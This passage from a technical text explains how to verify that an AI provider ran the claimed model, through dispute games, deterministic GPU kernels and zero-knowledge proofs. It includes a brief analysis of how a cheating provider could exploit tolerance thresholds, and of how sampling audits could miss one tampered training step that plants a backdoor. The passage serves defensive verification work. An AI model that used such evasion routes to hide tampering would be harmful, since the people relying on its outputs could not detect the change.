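Even after these changes, users still depend on the people who hold a rollup's upgrade keys. Unchained reported that in early 2026 Buterin complained that many rollups still relied on these keyholders, and said that the original plan for rollups "no longer makes sense". L2BEAT says that keyholders on Mantle, Base and OP Mainnet can change the contracts without giving users time to leave.

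The move has also concentrated risk in one supplier's software, SP1. Rollups that use SP1 for some or all of their proofs hold about 53% of rollup value. If Arbitrum One and OP Mainnet adopt it as planned, the share will rise to about 92%. A flaw in SP1 could then affect almost every large rollup at once. The amount a thief could steal would depend on each contract's other requirements, such as approval from Arbitrum's planned committee or Base's five-day wait for roots with only one kind of proof.

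## Checking AI computations only when challenged

In a dispute over a neural network, as in one over a rollup, the two sides narrow their disagreement to one step for the referee to check. But a large language model performs billions of multiplications for each token (a word or piece of a word). It runs on graphics processors (GPUs), whose parallel work doesn't form a single sequence of instructions to bisect. Machines that run the model correctly can also get slightly different results, which rollup designers take care to prevent in their systems.

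### Narrowing the dispute to one operation

An early attempt, *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), compiles each model into two versions. Alice runs the fast one on ordinary hardware. The slow one, used for disputes, runs on a simple virtual machine whose instructions an Ethereum contract can check. Running the whole model on Ethereum would be impractical, since even multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices there would take more than 3 billion gas, or 50 full blocks at the current limit.

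The slow version can't use a GPU, and its virtual machine has only 4 GB of memory, while the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model takes up about 26 GB. opML therefore splits the dispute into two phases. Alice and Carol first bisect the list of the network's operations, such as matrix multiplications, and can use their GPUs for this. Only the disputed operation goes to the virtual machine, which loads the data it needs piece by piece. With this design, opML can handle the LLaMA model on a PC with 32 GB of memory.

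Verde, which Arun and colleagues developed at the company Gensyn, extends the method to training. Suppose a client hires Alice and Carol to run the same 10,000 training steps, and they return different weights (the numbers a network learns). Both saved a checkpoint, a copy of the training state, every 100 steps. The dispute then proceeds as follows:

1. **Find the training step.** Alice and Carol send the referee the hashes of their checkpoints. These match at step 4,200 but not at step 4,300, so both re-run those 100 steps and hash the state after each one. The first mismatch is at step 4,237.
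2. **Find the operation.** Within that step, each side lists every operation, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree over this list, so neither side can change its list now. The referee looks for the first entry that differs.
3. **Decide who is right.** If the operations themselves differ, the referee consults the client's description of the model. If the inputs differ, the referee traces them back to an earlier operation or checkpoint that both sides accept. If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes the operation.

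Saving more checkpoints leaves less to re-run. With 100 checkpoints at each level, the two sides re-run about 1% of the training, but the checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model take up a few terabytes. With 20 checkpoints, they re-run under 6% and store a few hundred gigabytes. Hashing this model's full training state takes around 15 seconds, so hashing it after each of the 10,000 steps would take about 42 hours.

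Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. The client can therefore be the referee, but must know the model's structure, its starting weights and the training data. A smart contract would be a less convenient referee because neural networks use floating-point arithmetic, which Ethereum doesn't have built in. Gensyn's researchers left the use of a contract as referee for future work.

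### What a challenger needs

To check Alice's answer, Carol needs the same weights and input, the same software settings, and the same starting value for any random choices. She also needs hardware that can run the model. At 32 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 32 GB of memory for its weights alone.

Rollups publish the data that challengers need, but AI companies often keep their weights secret, and users may not want to publish their prompts. A company could commit to one model by publishing a hash of its weights, but Carol can't run a model from a hash. The referee would also need to see the weights used in the disputed operation. Challenges therefore work best for models with public weights, or where a contract or regulator gives selected checkers access.

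To keep prompts private, the operator in *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) publishes each request and answer in encrypted form. If someone objects, a committee decrypts them inside TEEs, re-runs the model there and votes on whether the answer matches. Anyone can request this check, but an outsider who can't read the prompt can't tell when to ask. The vote is also reliable only if honest checkers hold at least two-thirds of the staked money, whereas Verde needs only one honest provider.

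Carol also needs a reason to check because, as with rollups, she earns almost nothing from challenges if Alice rarely cheats. To give her one, opML makes Alice first publish only a hash of her address and her answer. Each checker then hashes their own address with the answer, and those whose hash falls below a set value must respond or pay a fine. A checker who hasn't run the model doesn't know whether they have to respond. This works poorly for yes-or-no questions, though, because a lazy checker can try both answers and see which one produces Alice's hash.

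### Why honest machines disagree

A floating-point number has a limited number of digits, so a computer rounds after each addition. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three numbers in a common 16-bit format:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503. But at this size the format can represent only every 32nd whole number, so the computer rounds the sum back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

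Each entry in a matrix product is often a sum of thousands of terms. Different GPUs add these terms in different orders, and their specialised matrix units also round differently. Badash and colleagues used two NVIDIA GPUs to multiply two short lists of numbers and add the products, 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001. An L40S returned 0 and an A100 returned 0.0020.

Even the same GPU can give a user different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to batching, or processing several users' requests together. The GPU may split each long sum among several cores to keep them busy when the batch is small, but use one core for the whole sum when the batch is large. The order of the additions therefore depends on how many other people are using the server.

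The lab asked the model Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A tiny rounding difference had changed which of two almost equally probable tokens ranked first, and everything after that token could differ as well. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the problem is especially serious for models that write out long chains of reasoning.

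Higher precision makes these changes rarer, but no level of precision eliminates them. Making the rounding errors ten times smaller makes changed tokens about ten times rarer. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, 31% to 100% of the problems in each test produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. LayerCast, a method that computes in 32 bits, reduced this to at most 0.51%.

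### Forcing identical results

Hashes match only if every bit matches, so Verde needs Alice, Carol and the referee to get exactly the same numbers. Gensyn's RepOps library achieves this by fixing the order in which a GPU adds up the terms within each matrix entry, though the GPU can still compute the entries themselves in any order. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines.

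Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch, a standard AI library, using 32-bit arithmetic for both:

| Model | GPU | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

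The slowdown would be greater compared with 16-bit arithmetic, which most AI developers use but RepOps didn't support. RepOps guaranteed matching results only for programs that fit on a single GPU, which rules out training large models. The client also has to pay at least two providers.

Computing in higher precision and rounding the results back adds less overhead. Arun and colleagues credit this method to a 2024 paper by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh. The first party records which way it rounded close cases so that the second can do the same. Training GPT-2 this way took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and produced 18 MB of rounding records per step. The method relies on errors never spreading beyond the extra digits.

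Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of additions only across batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). With its batch-invariant kernels, small GPU programs that keep this order, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a speed test, one GPU running Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with these kernels, compared with 26 seconds normally. The lab had done little to optimise the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built on this work in SGLang, software for running language models on servers.

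These kernels can still give different results on another type of GPU or with another software version. EigenAI therefore requires everyone to use the same type of GPU. On H100s, 10,000 runs matched exactly, and the custom kernels reached 95 to 98% of the speed of NVIDIA's own library. Results from an A100 and an H100 never matched, so Carol has to own or rent the same type of GPU as Alice. During testing, Alves and colleagues also found mismatches caused by faulty memory, which they fixed by turning on error correction. Without error correction, an honest operator could lose a bond because of a hardware fault.

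In September 2026, Cooper and colleagues came closer to identical results across GPU types with ReproFuse. It keeps the weights in 16 bits but adds in 32 bits, in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices, and avoids the specialised matrix units. In every test, its matrix multiplications in the network's linear layers matched exactly on all three GPUs. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Across all the tests, the final text differed on only one maths problem.

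That is still not enough for a dispute based on hashes. ReproFuse doesn't control how the GPU computes attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. The H100 and the other GPUs therefore gave identical scores for the top candidates at only 9.6% of token positions, even though they nearly always chose the same token. Suppose Alice uses an H100 and cheats in the last layer, while Carol uses an A100. Their first mismatch could be an honest difference in the first layer, so the referee would check the wrong operation and might rule against Carol.

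Badash and colleagues imitate Alice's GPU without changing her software. They worked out how NVIDIA's matrix units add and round, then reproduced the calculations on an ordinary processor. Their simulator, Hawkeye, exactly matched 4,096 × 4,096 matrix multiplications on three generations of GPU, provided they knew which GPU had done the original work. According to Cooper and colleagues, exact reproduction with Hawkeye is about ten times slower. That would be a serious drawback for a challenger who has to re-run everything, but a much smaller one for a referee who checks a single operation.

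### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows small differences between the outputs of honest machines. Before anyone uses a model, its owner runs it on several types of GPU and measures how much the output of each operation varies. Yao and colleagues used 50 inputs and four types of GPU, and set the thresholds at three times the largest differences to leave a safety margin. The owner publishes the thresholds along with hashes of the weights and the network's structure.

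In a dispute, Alice divides the network's operations into slices and commits to the values that enter and leave each one. Carol re-runs the slices and picks the first whose output differs from hers by more than the thresholds allow. Alice then divides that slice further, until one operation remains. By then both have accepted its inputs, so small differences from earlier operations no longer matter.

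The first test of that operation uses a mathematical limit on rounding error. When a computer adds n numbers one after another, its error is at most

(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error in one rounding, or 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. If 4,097 numbers have sizes that add up to 1,000, the sum can be off by at most about 0.24. Rounding errors usually cancel out in part. If they are independent and average zero, the error stays below about 0.015 with a probability of at least 99.93%.

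Alice has to prove that her output is within the limit. Even if it is, a committee can re-run the operation and vote on whether she exceeded the measured thresholds, which for language models are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the limit. But this stricter test needs an honest majority on the committee, so one honest challenger is no longer enough.

The system adds little work when nobody objects. On Qwen3-8B, its settings increased running time by 0.3%, although this excludes the overhead of using 32-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit. Yao and colleagues also tested BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Depending on the model, finding the disputed operation took 11 to 13 rounds and required the challenger to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one normal run.

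A dispute used about 2 million gas, which costs about 17 cents at late-2026 prices but would cost around $280 at 100 gwei. Posting a claim takes another 226,000 gas, or about 2 cents at the lower price. Conway and colleagues estimate that 1,000 tokens from GPT-3.5 cost a tenth of a cent in computing, so a service that sells short answers would have to combine many of them into one claim.

The thresholds also need updating. A new GPU or software version may round differently from those the owner tested, and an honest provider who uses it could end up in a dispute.

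### Whether a cheat can exploit the tolerance

The most obvious ways to save money, such as secretly using a smaller model or storing the model's weights with fewer digits, usually change the results far more than rounding does. A more careful cheat could try to change the final answer by making a tiny change in every operation, each within the limits.

Yao and colleagues tested this with an optimisation method that searched for the most effective changes. They ranked the possible wrong answers by how close each was to winning, divided them into five groups, and picked random targets from each group. The table shows the highest success rate in any group:

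| Limit on each operation | ResNet-152 | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case mathematical limit | 0% | 58.6% | 12.6% |
| Limit assuming independent errors | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured thresholds stopped every attack, even when the researchers made them three times as loose. They also caused no false alarms in honest runs on 1,000 inputs.

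However, the test probably underestimates the danger for language models. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so a random target usually makes no sense in context. On Qwen3-8B, the targets started roughly 20 points behind the leading token in the model's internal scores. The failed attacks narrowed that gap by about 0.8 points under the measured thresholds and by about 2 points under the looser ones.

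That could be enough to choose between two plausible tokens, though not to make the model write nonsense. In the models that Cooper and colleagues tested, the two best candidates were within 0.1 points of each other at about 1% of positions, or around ten times in a 1,000-token answer. If Alice's model is deciding who won a bet and "yes" and "no" are almost tied, she may be able to pick the winner without exceeding any threshold. Badash and colleagues similarly warn that if small differences are ignored, a malicious provider might use them to make harmful changes that nobody notices.

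Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed rule for near-ties, such as choosing the token that comes first alphabetically, which would stop Alice from choosing freely. But the rule needs a cutoff for near-ties, and a small change could still push a score across it. Honest machines could also disagree about cases at the cutoff. Requiring identical results avoids both problems, but then every operation has to match exactly, and everyone must use the same type of GPU or accept slower arithmetic.

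## Proving AI computations with validity proofs

Carol can check an answer from Alice, an AI company, by re-running the model, but she needs the weights and a machine that rounds numbers much as Alice's does. If Alice supplies a validity proof, Bob can check the answer without either. Alice commits to the weights once and proves that each answer came from them, and Bob checks the proof on an ordinary processor.

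In 2024, *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* described the largest language models as far beyond what proof systems could handle efficiently. By November 2026, FlashProve, a research prototype from Anthropic, could prove answers from a 400-billion-parameter model. Proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model without a proof, according to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

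### Why a zkVM is a poor fit

Alice could compile the model for a zkVM and prove it like any other program, but she would have to prove every instruction. A language model does about one multiplication per active parameter for each token, and Llama 4 Maverick, FlashProve's test model, has about 17 billion active parameters. In 2024, the zkVM *Jolt* could prove about 100,000 instructions a second on a MacBook, so proving the multiplications for one token would have taken about two days. Even a prover 1,000 times as fast would need almost three minutes per token.

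Much of what a zkVM proves is also unnecessary for a neural network. The network performs a fixed list of operations in a fixed order, so the proof doesn't have to track which instruction comes next or what each register holds. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) keeps Jolt's lookup tables but applies them directly to operations on whole arrays of numbers. The system reads these operations from an ONNX file, a common format for neural networks. According to the *JOLT Atlas* code page, it proves a run of nanoGPT, a toy language model, in 2.3 seconds. An older tool, ezkl, takes 237 seconds, plus about 400 to generate its keys.

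### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which is much easier to check than to do. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple way to check it in the 1970s. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but Alice claims that the last number is 51.

Bob picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and treats them as a column r. He multiplies B by r, which gives (28, 38), and then A by that result, which gives (104, 236). Multiplying Alice's C by r should give the same two numbers, but it gives (104, 239). Her error of 1 is multiplied by Bob's second number, so Bob misses it only if that number is 0. In a field of 2⁶⁴ elements, the chance of that is 1 in 2⁶⁴.

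For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, Bob does about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. But he still has to read all three matrices, and Alice may want to keep one of them secret. The sum-check protocol solves both problems. It starts by turning each matrix into a polynomial that gives the entry in row x and column y, counting from 0:

A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y

B(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y

C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

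The polynomials also have values at places outside the matrices. Bob picks one at random, say x = 2 and y = 3, and Alice tells him that C(2, 3) = 100. Since each entry of C is a row of A times a column of B, this must equal

A(2, 0) · B(0, 3) + A(2, 1) · B(1, 3) = 5 · 8 + 6 · 10 = 100

Bob doesn't look up these four values. Alice instead sends him a polynomial that gives both terms of the sum:

g(k) = A(2, k) · B(k, 3) = 2k² + 18k + 40

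He checks that g(0) + g(1) = 100 and picks a random k, say 4, for which g(4) = 144. He then needs only one value from each matrix, A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16, and checks that their product is 144. Alice uses her commitments to prove that these two values are correct.

If the corner entry were 51, C(2, 3) would be 106. Alice would then need a false g whose two terms add up to 106, and this false g could match the true g at no more than two values of k.

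A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 such rounds. In a deep network, A holds the previous layer's output, so A(2, 4) = 9 becomes the next claim to check. Bob and Alice work backwards this way until they reach the input.

### Why provers handle many tokens at once

Alice's GPU still multiplies the matrices in the normal way, and the proof adds work on top of that. For an a × n matrix times an n × b matrix, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) gives a proof whose circuit size grows with an + nb, the number of entries in the two matrices, instead of anb. If 512 tokens pass through a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, an + nb is about 19 million and anb is about 8.6 billion. The method saves nothing for a single token, because reading the weights takes as much work as multiplying by them.

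This saving also applies to language models, even though they write one token at a time. Once the answer is complete, Alice can run the whole text through the model in a single pass, which gives the model's prediction at every position. She then proves that each token of the answer matches the prediction at the position before it. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) certifies the finished text for this reason, and FlashProve also proves requests after they are completed.

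*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested DeepProve's software on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that going from 4 tokens to 32 increased proving time by a factor of only about 1.8.

### Lookup tables for everything else

A model applies non-polynomial functions between its matrix products. Softmax, for example, turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1. For scores of 2 and 1, the first share is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Normalisation needs square roots, and activation functions apply a curve or a cutoff to the numbers passed between layers.

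Provers handle these functions with lookup tables, as zkVMs do for bitwise operations. *NanoZK* (2026) uses tables with 16-bit inputs, which have 65,536 rows. A table for 32-bit inputs would have more than 4 billion, so provers split long inputs into pieces. For an exponential, the pieces are easy to recombine:

e^(−3.27) = e^(−3) × e^(−0.27)

Splitting an input into pieces lets two small tables and one multiplication replace one huge table. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system that covers all the common functions this way, using pieces of 5 to 12 bits.

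These functions are a small part of running a model without a proof, but they take up most of the proving time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) breaks down the proving time for four models with between one and two billion parameters, each run on 512 tokens. The proofs took 41 to 59 seconds. Softmax accounted for 56 to 64% of the time, while multiplying by the weight matrices took only 4 to 6 seconds.

Softmax takes so long to prove because attention compares every token with every other. With 512 tokens and 32 attention heads (separate sets of comparisons), each layer has 8.4 million softmax values to prove. Doubling the length of the text quadruples that number, which makes computations on long documents especially hard to prove.

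### Rounding to whole numbers

Finite fields have no decimals, so Alice multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds it. With a scale of 256, 0.73 becomes 187 and 1.3 becomes 333. Their product is 62,271, which she divides by 256 and rounds down to 243. This represents 0.9492 (243/256), and the exact product is 0.949. She must also prove that she rounded correctly by supplying the remainder, 63, and showing that it is less than 256.

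The loss of accuracy can be very small. NanoZK's tables changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001. Gailly and colleagues also report no significant loss.

But even rounding this small can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. So if Alice serves customers with ordinary floating-point software and then proves a whole-number version, the proof may not match the answer she sent. She has to either serve the version she proves or reproduce floating-point rounding inside the proof, which takes more work.

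FlashProve's published tests show how easily the model that is proved can differ from the model that is served. The proofs cover a public version of Maverick with 4-bit weights, but the run without proofs in the speed comparison used an 8-bit version. A company that served the 8-bit version couldn't use proofs of the 4-bit one.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang consider this gap acceptable for inference (running a finished model), which seems right only if customers receive the output of the version that Alice proves. They consider it unacceptable for training, where the aim is to show exactly what the GPUs did.

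### How fast provers are now

zkLLM, published in 2024, was the first system to reach models with 13 billion parameters, and it took just under 15 minutes per proof. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, reported proofs for GPT-2 in under 25 seconds in 2025. Both results cover less than a full answer. According to Gailly and colleagues, zkGPT proved only part of the work for a single token, and zkLLM proved only some components, such as softmax. Gailly and several of the others work for Lagrange Labs, which sells proofs, so they had a competing product to promote.

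Two systems released in the second half of 2026, FlashProve and one from the start-up Attestable, are far faster. Attestable's founders include two former StarkWare employees, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. The table also includes VerInf, an earlier open-source system that 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) compares with FlashProve. Attestable's figures come from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

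| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, one H100 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (17 billion active) | 24 requests of 1,024 | 221 seconds | 18.8 MB per request | 17 seconds |
| Attestable, one H100 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | about 16,000 | about 5 minutes | 4 to 8 MB | under 0.7 seconds |
| VerInf, one DGX Spark | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,000 | 14.3 hours | 93.6 GB | 17.7 hours |
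| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | 174 | 1 minute | – | 1 to 3.7 seconds |

A DGX Spark is a desktop machine that is much slower than an H100, which explains part of VerInf's disadvantage. DeepProve can also spread its work over several machines, which raises its top speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

Few developers say how long the model takes to run without a proof on the same hardware, so a rough way to compare systems is to multiply the number of active parameters by the number of tokens proved per second. The result is 1.9 trillion for FlashProve and 1.6 trillion for Attestable. *zkLLMPoT* reports proving 512 tokens in 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, which gives 51 billion. DeepProve reaches about 0.4 billion on GPT-2.

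This measure also gives an estimate of Attestable's overhead. FlashProve takes 72 times as long as a plain run, which implies that an H100 normally handles about 8,000 of Maverick's tokens a second. If the H100 did Gemma 4's multiplications at the same rate, Attestable would take about 80 times as long as a plain run. The estimate leaves out attention, which is a larger share of the work in a 16,000-token text.

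Published overheads deserve some caution. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) puts the overhead for a small network at around 1,000 times, but noze points out that the paper's own timings, 0.008 seconds to run the network and 0.6 seconds to prove the computation, give a factor of 75.

FlashProve's figures are easier to check than Attestable's because FlashProve's code is public. As of August, Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat its tests, and it described its results as early. Machine-checked mathematical proofs make up about 95% of FlashProve's code repository, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*. FlashProve's security depends on a hash function, so the recent warnings about elliptic curves don't apply to it.

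At full speed, FlashProve proves about 400,000 tokens an hour. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, proving costs $5 per million tokens, compared with about 7 cents for running the model without a proof. Alice can send the answer immediately and the proof later, but Bob would wait almost four minutes for a proof from a full batch. Proving a request alone takes about a minute but costs six times as much per token.

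Length is the tighter limit. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt. Attestable accepts about 16,000, a sixteenth of Gemma 4's context window, so a single long document can exceed both limits.

### Cheaper checks by sampling

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that avoids most of the proving work by checking only a sample of the computation. Alice commits to all the values inside the network, and Bob asks her to reveal a random path through it, from the output back to the input. He then recomputes the values on that path. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12 milliseconds. For the same model, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

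If Alice secretly used a different model, checking almost any path should expose her, but a change to a few values could easily go undetected. Each check also reveals the weights along the path. That part of the proof is about 1.7 MB, so after about 8,000 checks Alice would have sent as much data as a 7-billion-parameter model contains at 16 bits per weight.

### Keeping the weights secret

Rollups gain little from zero-knowledge, but AI companies need it if they want to keep their weights private. Sum-check alone would gradually reveal the weights. In the 2 × 2 example, Bob learned that B(4, 3) = 16. The polynomial for B has only four coefficients, so four values like this would usually be enough to work out the whole matrix. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) notes that sum-check is not zero-knowledge by itself. The prover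 has to hide the values it sends, for example with commitments.

In FlashProve, the provider first commits to the model's weights by computing a short fingerprint of them, which takes about 39 minutes of H100 time. Each later proof shows that the answer came from the committed weights, without revealing them. One commitment covers about 16 million requests, which would take a single H100 almost five years to prove, so the commitment adds negligible compute per answer.

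Customers could use this to catch a service that charges for an expensive model but secretly substitutes a cheap one, a danger that Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes. But the fingerprint shows only that the model stayed the same. If Alice commits to the cheap model from the start and labels it as the expensive one, all her proofs will be valid.

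Someone therefore has to connect the fingerprint to a particular model. Outsiders can do this if the weights are public. If the weights are secret, an auditor could inspect the model once and confirm that the fingerprint matches. Alice could also prove that the committed model achieved a certain score on a public test, an approach that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues credit to South and colleagues. A customer would then know that the model answering their questions earned that score.

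Bob usually still has to know the number and size of the network's layers to check the proof, and some companies treat these as trade secrets. The provider also still sees the customer's prompt, since it has to run the model on it.

### Proofs of training

Training is harder to prove than inference. After each forward pass, the training program works backwards through the network to compute how to adjust the weights. That takes two more matrix products for every one in the forward pass. The weights then change, so the prover needs a new commitment to them after every step.

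*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) saves some of this work by proving many layers and training steps together. Each step depends on the one before, but once training is over, the prover has all the intermediate values and can prove the layers and steps in any order. The system handled image networks with tens of millions of parameters. Kaizen (2024) instead uses recursion to merge each step's proof with the previous one, so the final proof stays the same size however long training lasts.

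For language models, researchers have mostly proved fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *zkLoRA* (2025) proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update with sum-checks and lookup tables. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a similar system, took about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one step for a model with 13 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* reports better timings, but they are for a forward pass on a 512-token test, which by itself doesn't show how the model was trained.

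Proving the training of the largest models would still take far longer than the training itself. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 16,384 H100s. If a prover could handle training as efficiently as FlashProve handles inference, at about 3.8 trillion operations a second per H100, the proof would take 10¹³ seconds on one H100, or 19 years on all 16,384. If each H100 did 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, the training took a little over two months, so the proof would take about 100 times as long on the same hardware. At that ratio, the proof for a $100 million training run would cost about $10 billion.

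That estimate is optimistic, because training needs more precise arithmetic than FlashProve's 4-bit weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues that the overhead is about 500,000. With that overhead, the proof would cost $50 trillion.

### Proving a sample of the training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore propose proving only a random sample of the run. The company would commit to its data, starting weights and training program in advance, and publish hashes of intermediate results as it trained. Devices on the network would record the traffic between machines, so the company couldn't later invent a run. An auditor would then pick steps at random. The company would re-run each one and use a zkVM to prove that a sample of its operations matched the published hashes.

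The zkVM would have special circuits for the floating-point formats that GPUs use, so the proof would cover the actual training arithmetic. The GPUs would have to give identical results when re-run. This requirement accounts for most of the estimated 2 to 10% increase in training cost, which doesn't include the cost of making the proofs. Nobody has built the system, and its designers estimate that a working demonstration would take about three years.

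Sampling works well against large-scale cheating. If a company falsified 1% of its training steps, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false step, provided each check is reliable. But if it tampered with a single step out of a million, perhaps to plant a backdoor, 300 checks would have only a 0.03% chance of finding it.

The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Maverick, the largest model whose answers FlashProve can prove, is a mixture-of-experts model, so the system couldn't verify its training.

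## Which design fits which AI computation

A proof that costs 70 times as much as running the model may be a bargain or a waste of money. It depends on how much harm a false answer could do and who else could check it. Four cases lead to different choices:

| | Small model that triggers a payment | Language model with many users | Training run bought from strangers | Model shown to an inspector |
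|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving overhead | about 75 | about 72 | 100 at the very least | about 72 |
| Acceptable delay | minutes | none for the answer, days for the check | days | weeks |
| Who could re-run it | anyone with the weights | anyone with the weights and a large GPU server | another paid provider | only people the developer lets in |
| Secret weights? | sometimes | often | not from the providers | usually |
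| Harm from one false result | the whole payment | usually small | possibly a hidden backdoor | a wrong decision about safety |
| Best fit | a proof every time | random checks | challenges | proofs of randomly chosen answers |

### Small models and irreversible payments

Suppose an insurance contract on Ethereum pays Dana $1,000 if a small neural network finds flood damage in a satellite photo. Nobody can reverse the payment. Proving a run of the small network whose timings noze checked takes 0.6 seconds and costs a fraction of a cent. With an optimistic design, a week-long challenge window would cost Dana 96 cents in interest, and someone would have to watch for false claims.

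Ethereum's fee for checking a proof matters more than the cost of generating it. The fee is about 2.5 cents at the gas price of late November 2026, but it would be about $40 at 100 gwei. At that price, one proof would have to cover more than 40 payments to cost less than waiting.

A flaw in the proof system could release the money immediately, so the contract should hold large payments until a second system, such as a TEE, confirms the result.

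### A language model with many users, in numbers

Suppose Alice's company uses Llama 4 Maverick to answer 10 million requests a month, each 1,024 tokens long including the prompt. An H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). FlashProve needs about nine seconds of H100 time to prove each request, which costs about 0.75 cents. Running the model costs 1/72 as much, about 0.01 cents per request.

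That is about 10 cents per million tokens, which looks realistic. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of running open models on rented hardware at 12 to 35 cents per million output tokens. Alice's total also includes prompt tokens, which take less computation than output tokens.

Running the model costs Alice about $1,050 a month. Checking adds:

| Method | Extra cost per month | What the checker needs |
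|---|---|---|
| Prove every answer | $75,000 | the proofs |
| Two watchers re-run every answer | $2,100 | the weights and prompts |
| Prove a random 1% | $750 | the proofs |
| Run the model in a TEE | under $75 | trust in the hardware |
| Re-run a random 1% | $10 | the weights and some prompts |

Users read their answers immediately, and a refund is usually enough if one turns out to be false, so waiting costs almost nothing. With rare disputes and no blockchain fees, the cost model says that proving every answer is cheaper than two watchers only if

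72 < 2 + W / 0.0105

where W is the cost of waiting per answer, in cents. W would have to be above 0.73 cents, which is a week's interest on about $7.60. If each answer released a payment larger than that, Alice should prove them all.

The GPU price has little effect on this result. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gave a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour. Raising the price from $2.74 to $3.53 moves the break-even payment only from about $7.10 to $9.10.

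Secret weights affect the choice more, because outsiders can't re-run the model. Alice can instead publish a Merkle root of the month's requests and answers, let an auditor pick 1% of them at random, and prove those. This takes less computation than two full re-runs. It also avoids sending the 188 terabytes of proofs a month that proving every request would produce, at FlashProve's 18.8 MB per request.

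### Random checks and fingerprints

If an auditor checks a random fraction s of the answers and n of them are false, the chance of missing every false one is

(1 − s)ⁿ

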